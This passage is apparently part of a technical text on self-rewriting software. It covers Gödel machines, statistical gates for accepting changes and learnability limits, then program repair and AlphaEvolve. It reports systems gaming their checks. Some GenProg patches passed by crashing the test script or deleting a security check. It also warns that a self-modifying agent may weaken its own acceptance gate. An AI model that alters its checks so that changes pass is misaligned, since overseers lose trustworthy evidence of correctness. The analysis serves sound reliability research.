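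For this reason Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal. His theorem shows that, if the axioms are consistent, starting the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will find the best possible program, or any improvement at all. Optimality is also relative to the axioms, so a valid proof can support a harmful change if they describe the users wrongly.

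The same condition applies to changes to the proof searcher and the utility function, so no part of the software has to be excluded from rewriting. The machine can adopt a new utility function only if adopting it is provably better according to the old one. Since utility covers the machine's whole remaining life, the effect of a rewrite on later rewrites is also part of the proof.

Nobody uses such a machine to maintain software, partly because the search takes too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-producing programs and gives longer programs a smaller share. If the right program has 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, it gets one part in $10^{20}$ of the time. At a billion steps per second, the search would need over 3,000 years for each step of that program. The machine may speed up its own searcher, but only after it finds a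 proof that the change helps.

The axioms are a bigger problem for a system built around a language model, because whether a new tool helps depends on how the model reacts to it, and nobody has axioms from which to derive that reaction. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a testing tool that suits one setup and confuses the agent in another. They consider proof impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions, and their system tests its changes on benchmarks instead.

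Schmidhuber answers the objection that the world is too uncertain for proofs by noting that the axioms can include probability theory, so the machine only has to prove that a change raises the expected reward. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Statistical Gödel Machines* and say the difficulty is obtaining the necessary model and proof for a complex learning system, which seems right. Schmidhuber also claims that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. This is less convincing, since engineers regularly make useful changes based on a trial. Schmidhuber had himself built learners that relied on measurements, using a "success-story algorithm" to undo self-modifications that had not been followed by faster reward. He considered this algorithm much weaker in theory than the Gödel machine, but current systems are closer to it.

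### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, from 1951, as the reason software cannot check its own changes. According to the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. The theorem applies only to behaviour. No procedure can decide for every program whether it ever deletes a file, although it is easy to check whether the program's text contains the word "delete".

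Suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether it converts dates correctly. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q, ignores the result, and then converts a date correctly. The new program converts dates correctly if and only if Q eventually stops, so the checker could be used to decide whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

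The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is correct. A checker can answer "don't know" in hard cases, and a loop can reject every candidate that gets this answer. Engineers can restrict the programming language to make proofs easier. Sometimes they can test every input. Dates written like "7.X.26" allow only 37,200 combinations (31 days × 12 months × 100 two-digit years), so a computer can run the date tool on all of them.

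Even a perfect result on all 37,200 combinations would not settle whether the new tool helps. One of them is "3.V.12", which in some emails is a part number rather than a date. A proof of correctness needs an exact specification, and nobody has written one for most of what an office assistant does. Missing specifications are a more common obstacle than undecidability. Schmidhuber also points out that the theorem concerns infinite input domains, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime.

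### What a test score can show

Passing a test-based gate shows that a change did better on certain tasks, which is weaker than showing that it helps. How much weaker depends on the number of candidate changes and the number of tasks. The calculations below use invented figures.

Suppose a loop writes 40 candidates, each of which would solve exactly half of all the tasks that users might set. It scores each candidate on 50 random tasks. By chance alone, the scores spread around 50% with a standard deviation of

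$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 7.1 \text{ points}$$

If a loop tests 40 candidates on 50 tasks each, and every candidate truly solves half of all tasks, each score has a standard deviation of about 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 40 independent scores lies on average about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate will score near 50 + 2.16 × 7.1 ≈ 65%. If the current version also solves half of all tasks, the best candidate will appear to be 15 points better when it is no better. On fresh tasks it would score about 50%. With 500 tasks per candidate, the best score would be about 55%.

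This example is somewhat extreme because it assumes the candidates' scores are independent. Real candidates usually share most of their code and run on the same tasks, so their scores rise and fall together and differ less by luck. But the error is always in the same direction, and it grows with the number of candidates.

Now suppose a single candidate breaks 2% of the requests that used to work. The loop replays 8 of these requests, chosen at random. The chance that all of them still work is

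$$0.98^8 \approx 0.85$$

so the harmful change passes 85% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the loop needs 149 replays, because $0.98^{149}$ is just under 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is three divided by the failure rate. The two hundred older requests in the calendar example would catch this change about 98% of the time. A change that breaks one request in a thousand would still get past them 82% of the time.

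These figures apply only to replays of randomly chosen requests that worked before. A batch of failures, such as the eight that MOSS collects before it starts a repair, cannot reveal regressions, because those requests had already failed. The figures also assume that the test oracle detects every broken result. If it detects only half of them, the loop needs 299 replays instead of 149.

### Estimating from old logs

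Replays use a lot of resources, and a loop cannot safely repeat some actions, such as sending invitations, so it may try to estimate from existing logs how a different choice would have turned out. Suppose a router, the part of the harness that picks a tool for each request, has handled 1,000 requests. It sent 900 to tool X, which succeeded on 540, and 100 to tool Y, which succeeded on 80. The loop would need to estimate how many of the 1,000 requests would have succeeded if the router had sent them all to Y.

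The standard method is inverse-probability weighting. Each request that went to Y also stands in for similar requests that could have gone there but didn't. If a request had a one-in-ten chance of going to Y, it counts ten times:

$$\hat{V}(Y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \text{ sent to } Y} \frac{r_i}{p_i}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of requests, $r_i$ is 1 if request $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $p_i$ is the probability that the router would send request $i$ to Y. If the router chose the 100 requests at random, every $p_i$ is 0.1, and the estimate is 80 × 10 / 1,000 = 80%. The same calculation for X gives 60%. With 100 tries of Y, the margin of error is roughly eight points either way, so Y looks clearly better.

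When every request has the same chance of going to Y, the weights add nothing to the plain success rate of 80 in 100. They matter when the router treats requests differently. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 requests were easy and 800 hard, and that the router preferred Y for the easy ones:

| | Requests | Sent to Y | Succeeded | Weight | Estimated successes if all went to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
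| Easy | 200 | 80 | 76 | 2.5 | 190 |
| Hard | 800 | 20 | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | | 350 |

Y still succeeded on 80 of its 100 requests, but the correct estimate for always using Y is now 35%. X succeeded on 540 of the 1,000 requests, so always using X would have had a success rate of at least 54%. A loop that assumed a random split would estimate 80% for Y and switch to the worse tool. To avoid this, the router has to log the probability with which it made each choice. Even the corrected estimate is unreliable, because each success on a hard request has a weight of 40, and one more would raise the estimate by four points.

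If Y had received no hard requests, weighting could not help, because $p_i$ would be zero for those requests and the formula divides by $p_i$. Y's overall success rate could then be anywhere from 19%, if it failed on every hard request, to 99%, if it solved them all. The log has even less information about a tool that the loop wrote last night, because that tool has handled no logged requests. Old logs can therefore help to choose between tools already in use, if the router chose with some randomness. For a new candidate, the loop has to replay requests or give the candidate a small random share of new ones.

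### Failures missing from the log

Weighting corrects for the router's choices but not for failures that never reach the log, and users who give up leave no failure report. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users write months in Roman numerals and the assistant fails every time for them, while the other 900 users see failures 5% of the time. If everyone sends equally many requests, the log shows a failure rate of 14.5%. If the 100 users then give up, the next month's failure rate is 5% although nobody has fixed anything, and any change the loop installed in between will appear to have worked.

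The faults that annoy users most may disappear from the log soonest, because those users stop coming back. A loop that ranks faults by the number of recent complaints will therefore tend to work on faults that people tolerate. It can reduce this bias by tracking which users leave, and by comparing the new version with an unchanged copy over the same period instead of with last month's figures.

The loop's own success causes a related bias. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, notes that most guarantees in learning theory fail for self-evolving agents, because the agent produces both the data and the evaluator used to revise it. Suppose the assistant starts asking users to confirm ambiguous dates such as "3/4/26", and users start writing out the month to avoid the question. Six months later, the recent logs contain hardly any ambiguous dates, so the check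 looks unnecessary. If the loop deletes the check, users go back to their old habit and the wrong entries return.

The loop can save older requests for testing and keep sending a few requests to the old version. Neither measure fully restores the original guarantee, since the old requests may no longer resemble what users want. Wu and colleagues point out that dividing time into periods and allowing an error rate in each doesn't solve the problem either. When the mix of requests changes, the statistical argument needs a new justification.

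### Using the same test set again and again

Even if users never changed, a loop could make its test scores less reliable by reusing the same test set. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRSI* that when a loop proposes and scores its changes on one fixed set of tasks, later candidates depend on how earlier ones did on those tasks. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. The calculation with 40 candidates assumed that the loop wrote all of them before seeing any scores. Adaptive search can make the scores more misleading, because each round builds on the lucky results of the last.

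Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst may do anything with the training data but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm that limits what comes back. The guarantee holds because the whole exchange between analyst and holdout has a short description, so only a few different exchanges are possible. The process can therefore end in only a few final versions, and it is unlikely that any of them looks good by luck alone.

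A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to every possible final version at once) gives an idea of the sizes. Suppose that the holdout has 2,000 tasks, that the loop runs for 40 rounds, and that it learns about the holdout only through the gate's replies. With 95% confidence, luck can raise the final version's score by no more than the following (arithmetic):

| What the gate reports | Most that luck can add |
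|---|---|
| One result, for a version fixed in advance | 2.7 points |
| Pass or fail in each round, with a new holdout after the second pass | 4.9 points |
| Pass or fail in each round | 8.8 points |
| The exact score in each round | 28 points |

These are worst cases, and an ordinary loop will usually do much better. Still, they suggest a simple precaution, telling the proposing model only whether a candidate passed. Many loops also let the model read traces of the failed tasks. Traces reveal far more than a score and let the model write a rule for one particular task, the equivalent of an overfitted patch in program repair.

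RRSI reuses the same tasks but tries to make the loop less responsive to luck. Before the search starts, Xia and colleagues run the unchanged harness repeatedly to measure how much its score varies. During the search, they reject any candidate that scores below the best result so far by more than this amount. Without this rule, the harness could get steadily worse through a series of losses, each small enough to pass for noise. The language model that proposes the changes also reviews each one before it is tested and rejects those that contain task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. These measures address some causes of overfitting, but they offer no guarantee like that of the reusable holdout, and Xia and colleagues check the result on other benchmarks.

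### Statistical certificates

The more direct solution is to test each promising candidate on data that played no part in choosing it. Wu and colleagues build their statistical version of the Gödel machine on this idea. The loop can use any search method to find a candidate. It then freezes the candidate, draws fresh test cases, runs both the old and new versions on them, and installs the new version only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis of no improvement at a chosen error level.

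Because a loop may do this hundreds of times, they also limit the total risk. Attempt number $k$ gets its own error level $\alpha_k$, and the levels together may not exceed a total $\delta$. One possible schedule is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With $\delta$ at 5%, the first attempt is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. If each test is valid, the chance that the loop ever installs a change that brings no improvement is at most 5%, however long it runs. Failed attempts count too, so each retry must pass a stricter test.

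Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that computes integrals, where they could calculate the true effect of every change. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When eight comparisons were enough to adopt a change, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one that brought no improvement. With fresh confirmation, none did, and the final success rate rose slightly, from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many comparisons. Under a stricter definition of success, eight comparisons led to no bad adoptions either, so confirmation tripled the number of comparisons without any benefit. Testing each candidate at the 5% level, without the shared limit on total risk, did as well as the full method and used fewer comparisons. The experiment supports fresh confirmation more than it supports the shared limit.

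They also trained an image classifier in two rounds. In the second, the best candidate gained 0.43 points on the data used to select it, which the loop would have recorded as an improvement without fresh data. On 25,000 fresh draws, it lost 0.02 points, and the system kept the old version.

Tests this cautious reject some real improvements. In one of their calculations, with at most 512 comparisons per candidate, a modest real improvement passed 29% of the time at the 5% significance level and under 5% of the time at the stricter level left for a tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many comparisons are enough for their simplest test. For an 80% chance of accepting a true gain at the 5% level, about 1,800 comparisons are enough if the gain is ten points, and about 45,000 if it is two points (arithmetic from their formula). More efficient tests can work with fewer, but a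 loop that serves one office may never collect enough evidence to confirm small improvements.

A long run of rejections can also mean that the candidate changes are poor. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses shifts in the candidates' performance to tell whether the system is limited by how it writes changes or how it validates them. The two problems need different fixes, since more test data won't help a loop that no longer produces useful changes.

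### When the range of possible versions keeps growing

Two thousand test tasks may be plenty for choosing among ten versions of a date tool but far too few for choosing among all the programs an agent could write. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when a learner that changes itself can still learn from a limited amount of data.

A family of predictors (rules that assign an answer to each input) is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough to find a nearly best member of the family with high probability, whatever the distribution of inputs. The VC dimension measures how flexible the family is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a rule for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. If the date tool can add a separate exception for every email it has got wrong,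 its VC dimension is infinite. It can then match any log perfectly, so a perfect match is no evidence about how it will handle the next email.

Wang and colleagues consider everything the agent could turn into under its own rule for accepting changes. They write $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}(u)$ for the set of all predictors contained in any version it could reach, where $u$ is the utility that guides its choices. Their theorem is that this set is PAC learnable if and only if there is a finite number $K$ with

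$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}(u)) \le K$$

Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because many simple versions can together form a very flexible set. The proof applies a classical result about fixed families to a new object, the set of reachable predictors.

They also propose a rule with two gates. A change must keep the agent within a family that someone fixed in advance, with VC dimension at most $K$. It must also lower the error on separate validation data by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely gap between measured and true error anywhere in the family, and $\tau$ is the real improvement required. With $R$ for true error and $\hat{R}$ for measured error, the reasoning takes one line:

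$$R_{\text{new}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{new}} + \varepsilon \le \hat{R}_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon - \tau \le R_{\text{old}} - \tau$$

So, with high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. If an agent starts with 30% errors, the best member of its family makes 10%, and $\tau$ is two points, it can accept at most ten changes (20 / 2). As long as nobody used the validation data to choose the family or the thresholds, the loop can reuse them, because $\varepsilon$ covers every member of the family at once.

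The rule is very strict in practice. The gap $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{K/n}$, where $n$ is the number of validation examples. If $K$ is 100, $n$ is 10,000 and the constant in the formula is 1, $\varepsilon$ is about ten points, so a change would have to show an improvement of over twenty points to pass. A harness made of code and text is also far more flexible than $K = 100$ suggests. Limiting it to 100 kilobytes would satisfy the theorem by making the number of possible harnesses finite, but the resulting limit on the VC dimension is 800,000. For an engineer, the size of $K$ relative to the available data is therefore more useful to know than whether $K$ is finite.

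The guarantees also depend on assumptions that don't hold for a deployed assistant. The examples must be independent draws from a distribution that never changes, and the validation data must be independent of the training data. Logs don't meet these conditions when users give up or adapt to the latest version. When outcomes affect which data are selected, Wang and colleagues require a correction such as importance weighting, the general form of the method used for the two tools. They analyse one kind of change at a time, but a real loop may edit memory, tools and control code together. The limit then has to apply to the combined changes, and they leave open how to calculate a usable one for such a system.

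The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible distribution, including the worst, so it does not predict that a loop without a limit will fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better than such guarantees suggest. Their result that an agent will destroy its own ability to learn also assumes that the agent's utility rewards flexibility for its own sake. The theorem supports the more modest conclusion that good validation scores alone guarantee nothing if the agent can keep enlarging the set of things it might become.

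The two-gate rule and the statistical certificates require that the agent not alter the gate. An agent that gains by passing the gate may also gain by weakening it, and a check on changes to the gate would itself need protection. Wang and colleagues describe this regress without claiming to solve it. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the access to fresh data and the record of how much risk has been used in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite. Schmidhuber's machine did not need such a layer, because its proofs covered how each change would affect all later ones. A test result covers only the version tested, so a loop that relies on tests needs some part that it cannot change.

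## Experiments in genetic programming and automatic program repair

Long before language models could write code, researchers ran programs that repeatedly edited software and kept whatever passed a test. The edits were largely random, so the results are a good record of which changes pass a test suite when nothing else checks them.

### One generation of genetic programming

Genetic programming represents a program as a tree. In the formula 7 × w, the multiplication sign is the root, and the number 7 and the variable w are its two branches. A search can replace any branch with another branch or a smaller tree, and the result still runs. Random changes to the characters in a program's text would mostly produce something that doesn't run.

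Suppose the calendar assistant needs a formula that converts a delivery time of w weeks and d days into days. The right formula is 7 × w + d, but the search has only three tests to go by. One week and no days should give 7, one week and three days should give 10, and two weeks and one day should give 15. The fitness function adds up the errors on the three tests, so a lower figure is better. The search starts from four random programs:

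| Program | Outputs on the three tests | Total error | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| w + d | 1, 4, 3 | 24 | 0 |
| 7 × w | 7, 7, 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 + d | 7, 10, 8 | 7 | 2 |
| w × d | 0, 3, 2 | 27 | 0 |

Selection picks the parents of the next generation, favouring fitter programs. A common method is to draw a few programs at random and keep the best. Suppose selection picks 7 × w and 7 + d.

Crossover then swaps a random branch of one parent with a random branch of the other. If the whole of 7 × w is swapped with the 7 in 7 + d, the children are (7 × w) + d, which has no error, and 7, which has an error of 11. Mutation changes a random part of a single program. Changing the w in 7 × w to d gives 7 × d, which has an error of 26, so selection will probably drop it in the next round.

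Real searches usually need many more programs and generations than this. Even this small search would have gone wrong with only the first two tests, because 7 + d would have had no error on them. The search would have stopped at that formula, which works only for deliveries of one week and a few days.

The last two columns of the table also rank the programs differently. 7 × w has the lowest total error, but 7 + d passes the most tests, and the other two programs pass the same number. A search that only counts passed tests has much less information about which programs are nearly right, and this became a problem in program repair.

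### GenProg and its 55 repairs

GenProg applies this kind of search to bugs in existing C programs. It needs the program, tests that the program passes, and at least one test that it fails. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, describes the 2012 version, in which each candidate is a patch, a short list of edits. An edit deletes a statement, inserts one before another, or replaces one with another.

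GenProg copies every statement it inserts from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that programmers who make a mistake in one place have often written the correct code in another. It copies only statements whose variables exist at the new location. Under 10% of its candidates failed to compile, compared with 32% in earlier work without this restriction.

GenProg chooses where to edit by comparing which statements the failing and passing tests execute, a cruder version of the method behind the Ochiai score. A statement gets a weight of 1 if only failing tests execute it, 0.1 if both failing and passing tests do, and 0 if no test does.

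The fitness of a patch is a weighted count of the tests the patched program passes, with the originally failing tests counting double. To save time, GenProg first runs all the failing tests and a random tenth of the others, and runs the full suite only on the most promising patches. Crossover joins the edit lists of two parents and drops each edit with a probability of one half. The search ends when a patch passes every test.

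To collect bugs, Le Goues and colleagues looked through the version histories of eight open-source programs, including PHP, Python and the network analyser Wireshark, for revisions that made a program pass tests it had previously failed. This gave them 105 defects in programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They ran ten searches in parallel for each defect, with 40 patches per generation, and stopped after ten generations or twelve hours.

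GenProg produced patches that passed the tests for 55 of the 105 defects. A successful search took 96 minutes on average, and the cloud computing for the whole experiment cost $403, or $7.32 per repair. squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, the project page of GenProg's developers, reports the same 55 repairs at $8 each.

In these figures, "repaired" means that the tests passed. Le Goues and colleagues compared two of the patches with the developers' own fixes and left the rest for later study. One of the two was for a bug that made Python convert the year "70" wrongly. The developers had removed 17 lines of special processing and a table that those lines used. GenProg removed the same lines but left the table, which takes up a little memory and is otherwise harmless.

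### How many of the patches were correct

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied each published patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the inputs in the test suite and compared the outputs with the right answers. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output on every input in the suite, and correct if the patch removes the defect.

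GenProg's developers had published 414 patches for the 55 defects. Only 110 of them were plausible, and these covered 18 defects. Five patches were correct, and these covered two defects, one of which was the Python year bug. Qi and colleagues found much the same for two related systems, RSRepair, which makes similar edits by purely random search, and AE, which works through the possible edits in a fixed order. (For RSRepair, they checked only the first five patches per defect.)

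| System | Defects attempted | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the drop from 55 to 18 came from test scripts that didn't check the output. For libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only for exit code 0, which usually means that no error occurred, so a patch could corrupt the image and still pass.

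The script that ran the PHP tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's test harness ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch that made the script crash, or end early with exit code 0, therefore counted as a success. The search kept any patch the harness accepted, and breaking the script was easier than fixing the bug. An agent that runs its tests with harness code it has just rewritten would have the same weakness.

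The further drop from 18 to 2 has a different cause, since these patches did pass the tests when the tests worked as intended. Qi and colleagues read each patch in context and compared it with the developers' version. For every plausible patch they judged incorrect, they also wrote a test that the patched program fails, so anyone can check the verdict by running that test. They also found that 36 of the 105 supposed bugs were deliberate changes to what the program does. In those cases, the search had to reproduce a design decision from a test.

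Fan Long and Martin Rinard, two of the four researchers who wrote the reanalysis, had built competing repair systems, which is a reason to read their comparisons carefully. But GenProg's developers had chosen the defects, and the failing tests are public, so the result seems reliable for this set of bugs.

### Kali, a tool that only deletes

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or making the program leave a function early. Qi and colleagues explain that often only one test exercises a faulty feature, so removing the feature eliminates the failure without causing any other test to fail.

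Some of these deletions were dangerous. One libtiff defect was a badly written check against integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space reserved for it. The test suite included a case where the check wrongly stopped the program, but no case where the check was needed. The generated patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that let remote attackers run their own code. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

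Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality, to see how much the genetic search contributed. Kali forces an if-condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return, or deletes a statement. It ranks statements by how likely they are to be involved in the defect and tries these edits on the top 500 in a fixed order, without a population, crossover or fitness score.

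Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for three, matching or beating each of the other systems on both measures. It considered at most 1,700 candidates per defect and usually found its patch within tens of minutes. Two of its three correct patches fixed defects that the developers had also fixed by deleting an if-statement.

Qi and colleagues suggest using Kali's patches as clues rather than as repairs, because a deletion that makes a failure disappear often points to the exact line that needs work. A self-rewriting agent could use deletions the same way during diagnosis, as long as it never installs them. Kali is also a useful baseline, since a repair method that does no better than deletion has not shown that it can repair anything.

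### Patches that fail independent tests

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), by Smith, Barr and colleagues including Claire Le Goues, the lead author of the 2012 study, tested the problem directly by using one test suite to make patches and a separate suite to judge them. The patches were for 998 faulty versions of six homework programs from an introductory programming course. The course instructor had written one suite from the assignments' requirements. A tool called KLEE generated most of the other by working out inputs that would exercise every branch of a correct solution.

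GenProg found a patch for 60% of the versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. Each patch necessarily passed all the tests that GenProg had used, but the median patch passed only 75% of the independent tests.

The program's starting quality also mattered. TrpAutoRepair (originally named RSRepair) often made programs worse when they already passed most of their tests. Such programs have more working behavior that a careless edit can break, and fewer bugs to fix. Deployed assistants are mostly in this position, because they handle the great majority of requests correctly before any repair.

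Smith and colleagues also compared the tools with the students, who could see how many tests their programs passed but not what the tests were. The students' fixes also overfitted, and the tools did no worse. But a first-year student's changes to working software would normally be reviewed before they were installed, so this result doesn't show that the tools' fixes can be installed without review.

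The programs were tiny, with 13 to 24 lines in the instructor's versions. Their size made it possible to write two thorough test suites for each program, but the 75% figure may not apply to large systems. A later paper, *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, by Motwani, Soto, Le Goues and colleagues, examined four repair tools on larger, real Java programs and treated overfitting as an established problem. Qi and colleagues cite a separate analysis of patches for Java bugs, in which only 8 of 42 plausible patches were undoubtedly correct.

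### The case for GenProg, and what better tests changed

In the 2012 study, Le Goues and colleagues wrote that developers must inspect and validate patches before installing them, and cited evidence that even an incorrect patch can save a developer time. They also pointed to a survey of 2,000 human fixes to operating systems, of which between 14% and 24% were wrong. On this view, GenProg's patches are suggestions, and they can be worth $7.32 each even if few are correct. The defence is fair, but it depends entirely on how well developers review the patches.

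One could blame the tests for the results of the reanalysis, and Smith and colleagues found some support for this. When they let the tools use a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructor's tests, the patches improved as the share grew. The source of the tests also mattered. Patches made with the instructor's tests did much better on the generated suite than patches made with the generated suite did on the instructor's tests.

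On large programs, better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty test scripts, added new tests and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it produced none.

The conclusion that stronger tests don't help GenProg is true if the aim is to get more correct patches. But for a loop that installs changes without review, no patch is much better than a wrong one.

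The reruns produced nothing partly because GenProg, which reuses lines already in the program, could not make the right edits. Qi and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,000 changes by human programmers, in which only 3% to 17% could have come entirely from such lines. The test results also gave GenProg little guidance. For most of the defects, the unpatched program failed only one test, so there was no intermediate score to distinguish a nearly correct patch from a useless one.

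*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) automatically generated extra tests for 224 Java bugs and found that they changed the patches but rarely made a wrong one right. This is because a tool can generate inputs easily but not the right answers. For inputs that worked before, it can use the old program's output as the answer, which helps to catch regressions. It can't do this for inputs that triggered the bug, because the old output is wrong.

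The later systems that did better used a wider range of edits and information from outside the test suite. The possible edits in SPR, one of Long and Rinard's systems, included a correct patch for 20 of the 105 defects. For 12 of these, the correct patch was the first to pass the tests. For the other eight, an incorrect patch passed first.

Their next system, Prophet, learned what successful patches tend to look like from a large collection of human fixes and tried similar patches first. It found correct patches for 14 defects, seven times as many as GenProg, but left most of the defects unrepaired.

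### Making working software faster

The same search has been more successful at speeding up programs that already give the right answers. This use is called genetic improvement, and its best-known example is work on Bowtie2, a program that finds where short pieces of DNA belong in a genome.

William Langdon and Mark Harman report in *Optimising Existing Software with Genetic Programming* that their system evolved a version of a 50,000-line program that ran 70 times faster on average and did its job at least as well. Like GenProg, the system evolved patches to the existing code rather than a whole new program.

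The 70-fold gain applies to single DNA sequences of 36 letters from one type of scanner. Langdon and Harman measured it on sequences that the search had not used, and the evolved version's matches were very slightly better than the original's.

Langdon (2015) then tried the evolved version on a different kind of data, paired sequences from human blood studies at University College London's cancer institute. It was still faster than the original Bowtie2. It was also more than four times faster than BWA, the tool the institute was using, while taking less memory and finding similar matches. Langdon would normally recommend repeating the optimisation for new data, so a 70-fold gain should not be expected wherever the program runs.

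Genetic improvement has a better test oracle than repair because the original program is correct, or nearly so, and can supply the right answer for any number of inputs. The search also gets a graded score, such as the percentage of running time saved. An agent that turns a common sequence of steps into a faster tool has the same advantage, but an agent that repairs a logged failure doesn't.

### Why so many changes pass the tests

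In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues measured how often programs still pass their tests after random edits. They copied, deleted or swapped random pieces of code in the parts of 22 programs that the tests execute, making at least 200 variants of each program with each kind of edit. Of these variants, 36.8% passed every test in the program's full test suite, and no program had a rate below 21%.

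Weak tests explain part of this. The average was 44% for ordinary software, whose tests covered less than half of the code, and between 27% and 30% for small programs with very thorough tests. The remaining changes seem to be mostly harmless. Schulte and colleagues inspected 35 passing variants of a simple sorting program, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Some printed different spacing, and others did redundant work or changed a value the program never used again. They conclude that passing variants often still do the program's job, but inspecting one very simple program provides little evidence about a web server.

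When they tested the sorting program only for whether it compiled and ran without crashing, the share of passing variants rose to 85%. This suggests how little the libtiff scripts could detect, and the same applies to the checks MOSS uses to confirm that a restarted assistant is running.

Random changes that pass the tests are mostly harmless, yet the reanalysis of GenProg found that its plausible patches were mostly wrong. The results differ because a random change can pass by having no effect that matters, while a patch has to make a failing test pass. The patch must therefore alter the program's behaviour, and the easiest way to do that is often to remove something.

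Because of this tolerance, a search can change a program many times while keeping it working. Schulte and colleagues applied 250 successive random changes to a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions, and it never failed a test. Random changes can also repair bugs by chance. The group planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each that passed a set of tests, none of which revealed the bug. For eight programs, at least one variant also passed the test that did reveal it, but picking out that variant still requires such a test.

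The tolerance makes testing harder, because a real error may never reach the output. In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) replaced intermediate values with random ones while large evolved programs were running. Across 9.7 million disruptions, 99.7% of the test outputs stayed the same.

The effect of a disruption shrank exponentially with its depth in the program tree, at a rate between $e^{-depth/3}$ and $e^{-depth/5}$. At those rates, between 0.7% and 5% of the effect of a disruption 15 levels down would be left. *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* also finds that many mutations have little or no effect on fitness.

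Those programs were deeply nested formulas, and an agent's harness is built differently, so the percentages don't carry over, though the mechanism probably does. If a rewritten tool passes a wrong value to a step that ignores it on most requests, a replay that checks only the final results will rarely reveal the mistake. Checking the changed component's inputs and outputs would find it sooner.

### Language models take over from random mutation

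AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the evolutionary loop but replaces random edits with ones made by a language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts. A generator takes some of the better programs found so far and prompts a language model to produce changed versions. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions and serves as the fitness function.

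According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer has to set up the search by supplying task instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. The system then draws earlier programs and prompts from its store, has the model write changes, compiles the results and scores them. Only the best correct programs go back into the store.

AlphaEvolve can avoid filling its store with near-copies of one solution by evolving several populations separately, or by keeping the best program of each kind, such as the best of each length.

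Unlike GenProg, the model can write statements that occur nowhere in the program, use a known algorithm from another field, and make several coordinated edits at once. It also starts from an understanding of the problem in words, whereas GenProg used only a list of passed and failed tests.

Google has applied AlphaEvolve to its own computing systems. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for research, lists its uses as scheduling work in data centres, speeding up matrix multiplication code, designing hardware circuits and improving compiler-generated code. The survey repeats what AlphaEvolve's developers reported. Only Google can measure the effect of a new scheduling rule in its data centres, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

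The mathematical results are easier to check, because anyone with the construction can compute its score. Other groups have reached similar results with their own systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmark problems. This supports the general method, although the comparison uses AlphaEvolve's published figures rather than a new run under equal conditions.

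Designing the evaluator still takes a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Their problems were exactly stated, whereas a software office assistant has to infer from a complaint what the right result would have been, and may have only one night to do so.

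### What carries over to self-rewriting agents

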